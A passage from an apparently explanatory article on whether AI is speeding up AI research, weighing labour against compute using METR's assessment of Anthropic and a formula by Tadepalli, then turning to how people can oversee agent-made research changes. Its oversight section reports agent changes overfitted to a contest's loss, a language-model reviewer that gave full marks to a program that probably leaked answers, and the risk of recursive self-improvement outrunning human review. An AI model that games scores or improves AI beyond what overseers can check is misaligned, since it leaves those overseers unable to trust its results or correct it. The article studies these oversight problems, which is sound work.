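METR's test also bears on a dispute about computing power. An AI researcher may produce ideas very quickly, but testing them still requires paying for chips. Eth and Davidson recognise that a fixed supply of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and that training a new generation of models may take months. They think more efficient algorithms could ease both limits by making experiments and training runs shorter.

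Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives labour and computing power almost equal importance:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in AI researchers would make progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stayed the same, and ten times as fast if chips also increased tenfold. Adding researchers would always help, whereas a stricter view of the bottleneck would put a ceiling on the speed of progress for any given number of chips.

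The dispute now centres on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that larger training runs did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

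Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used for experiments, not the final training run. A company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive. If labour and research compute rose in step, labour would account for 55% of the growth under the formula. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. AI arguably also deserves some credit for the extra chips if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. That would change the credit for past progress, but AI researchers with no new chips would still have achieved less.

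The speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The estimate also does not separate improvements that someone understood from those that people or agents selected only by score, so even a large speed-up would not show whether AI can improve AI without understanding it.

The speedrun shows the bottleneck at a smaller scale. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". For METR's agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Some of that was waste, since the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs. But replacing a person's judgement with an agent's trial and error does tend to shift costs from labour to computing. Knowing which experiments to skip is worth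 far more at the scale of the largest language models, where one full test can cost millions of dollars.

Anthropic's statements emphasize both compute and algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite the large contribution from algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These views are compatible because better algorithms can reduce the compute each model needs while the search for those algorithms uses more compute.

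### What this means for oversight

People can review a change that they can read. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed ten changes by METR's two best agents and would have accepted seven. Of the other three, one had no effect and two were too closely fitted to the exact loss that ended the contest. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants to find its five changes. A reviewer who reads only the final changes therefore has far less to read than the agent wrote, and can catch problems that don't show up in the score.

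People have more trouble reviewing changes as they arrive faster. Prime Intellect's two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and OPAL rewrites the optimizer while a model is training. If a person had to approve each of OPAL's edits, training would have to pause or continue with the old rule. Language models can review code much faster, but the one in CliffSearch gave full marks to a program that had probably leaked the answers. Even a reviewer who reads an optimizer's code carefully can't tell from it what the models it trains will learn.

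People have to rely almost entirely on tests to judge a black-box rule, and tests reveal failures only under the conditions they cover. VeLO, for example, succeeded on small tasks but was unstable on a much larger model. But a black-box rule stays fixed once its outer loop has finished, so engineers can test it for as long as they like before using it. This is harder with code that an agent keeps rewriting. Engineers can also restrict what the rule controls, as in Celo2, which leaves the learning rate to the user.

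Scepticism about black-box rules should extend to Adam, which people adopted mainly because it worked. Years of use on many kinds of models have since shown where Adam fails and how to fix it. A newly discovered rule has no such history, and if search replaced the rule every few weeks, no rule would be used long enough to build one.

Another approach is to monitor the results of research instead of each change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories publish figures on how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents' actions, and how they divide up their computing power. Tadepalli's analysis favours rules that limit the compute available for research, which would slow every search method whether or not people could read its discoveries.

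OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a limit would cover any improvement in pretraining, including one that nobody could explain. But Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A better learning rule for that stage, the kind DiscoRL's outer loop searches for, could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score.

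Kaplan still agrees with the aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but it may be hard to tell when that oversight is most needed. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check such judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's research.
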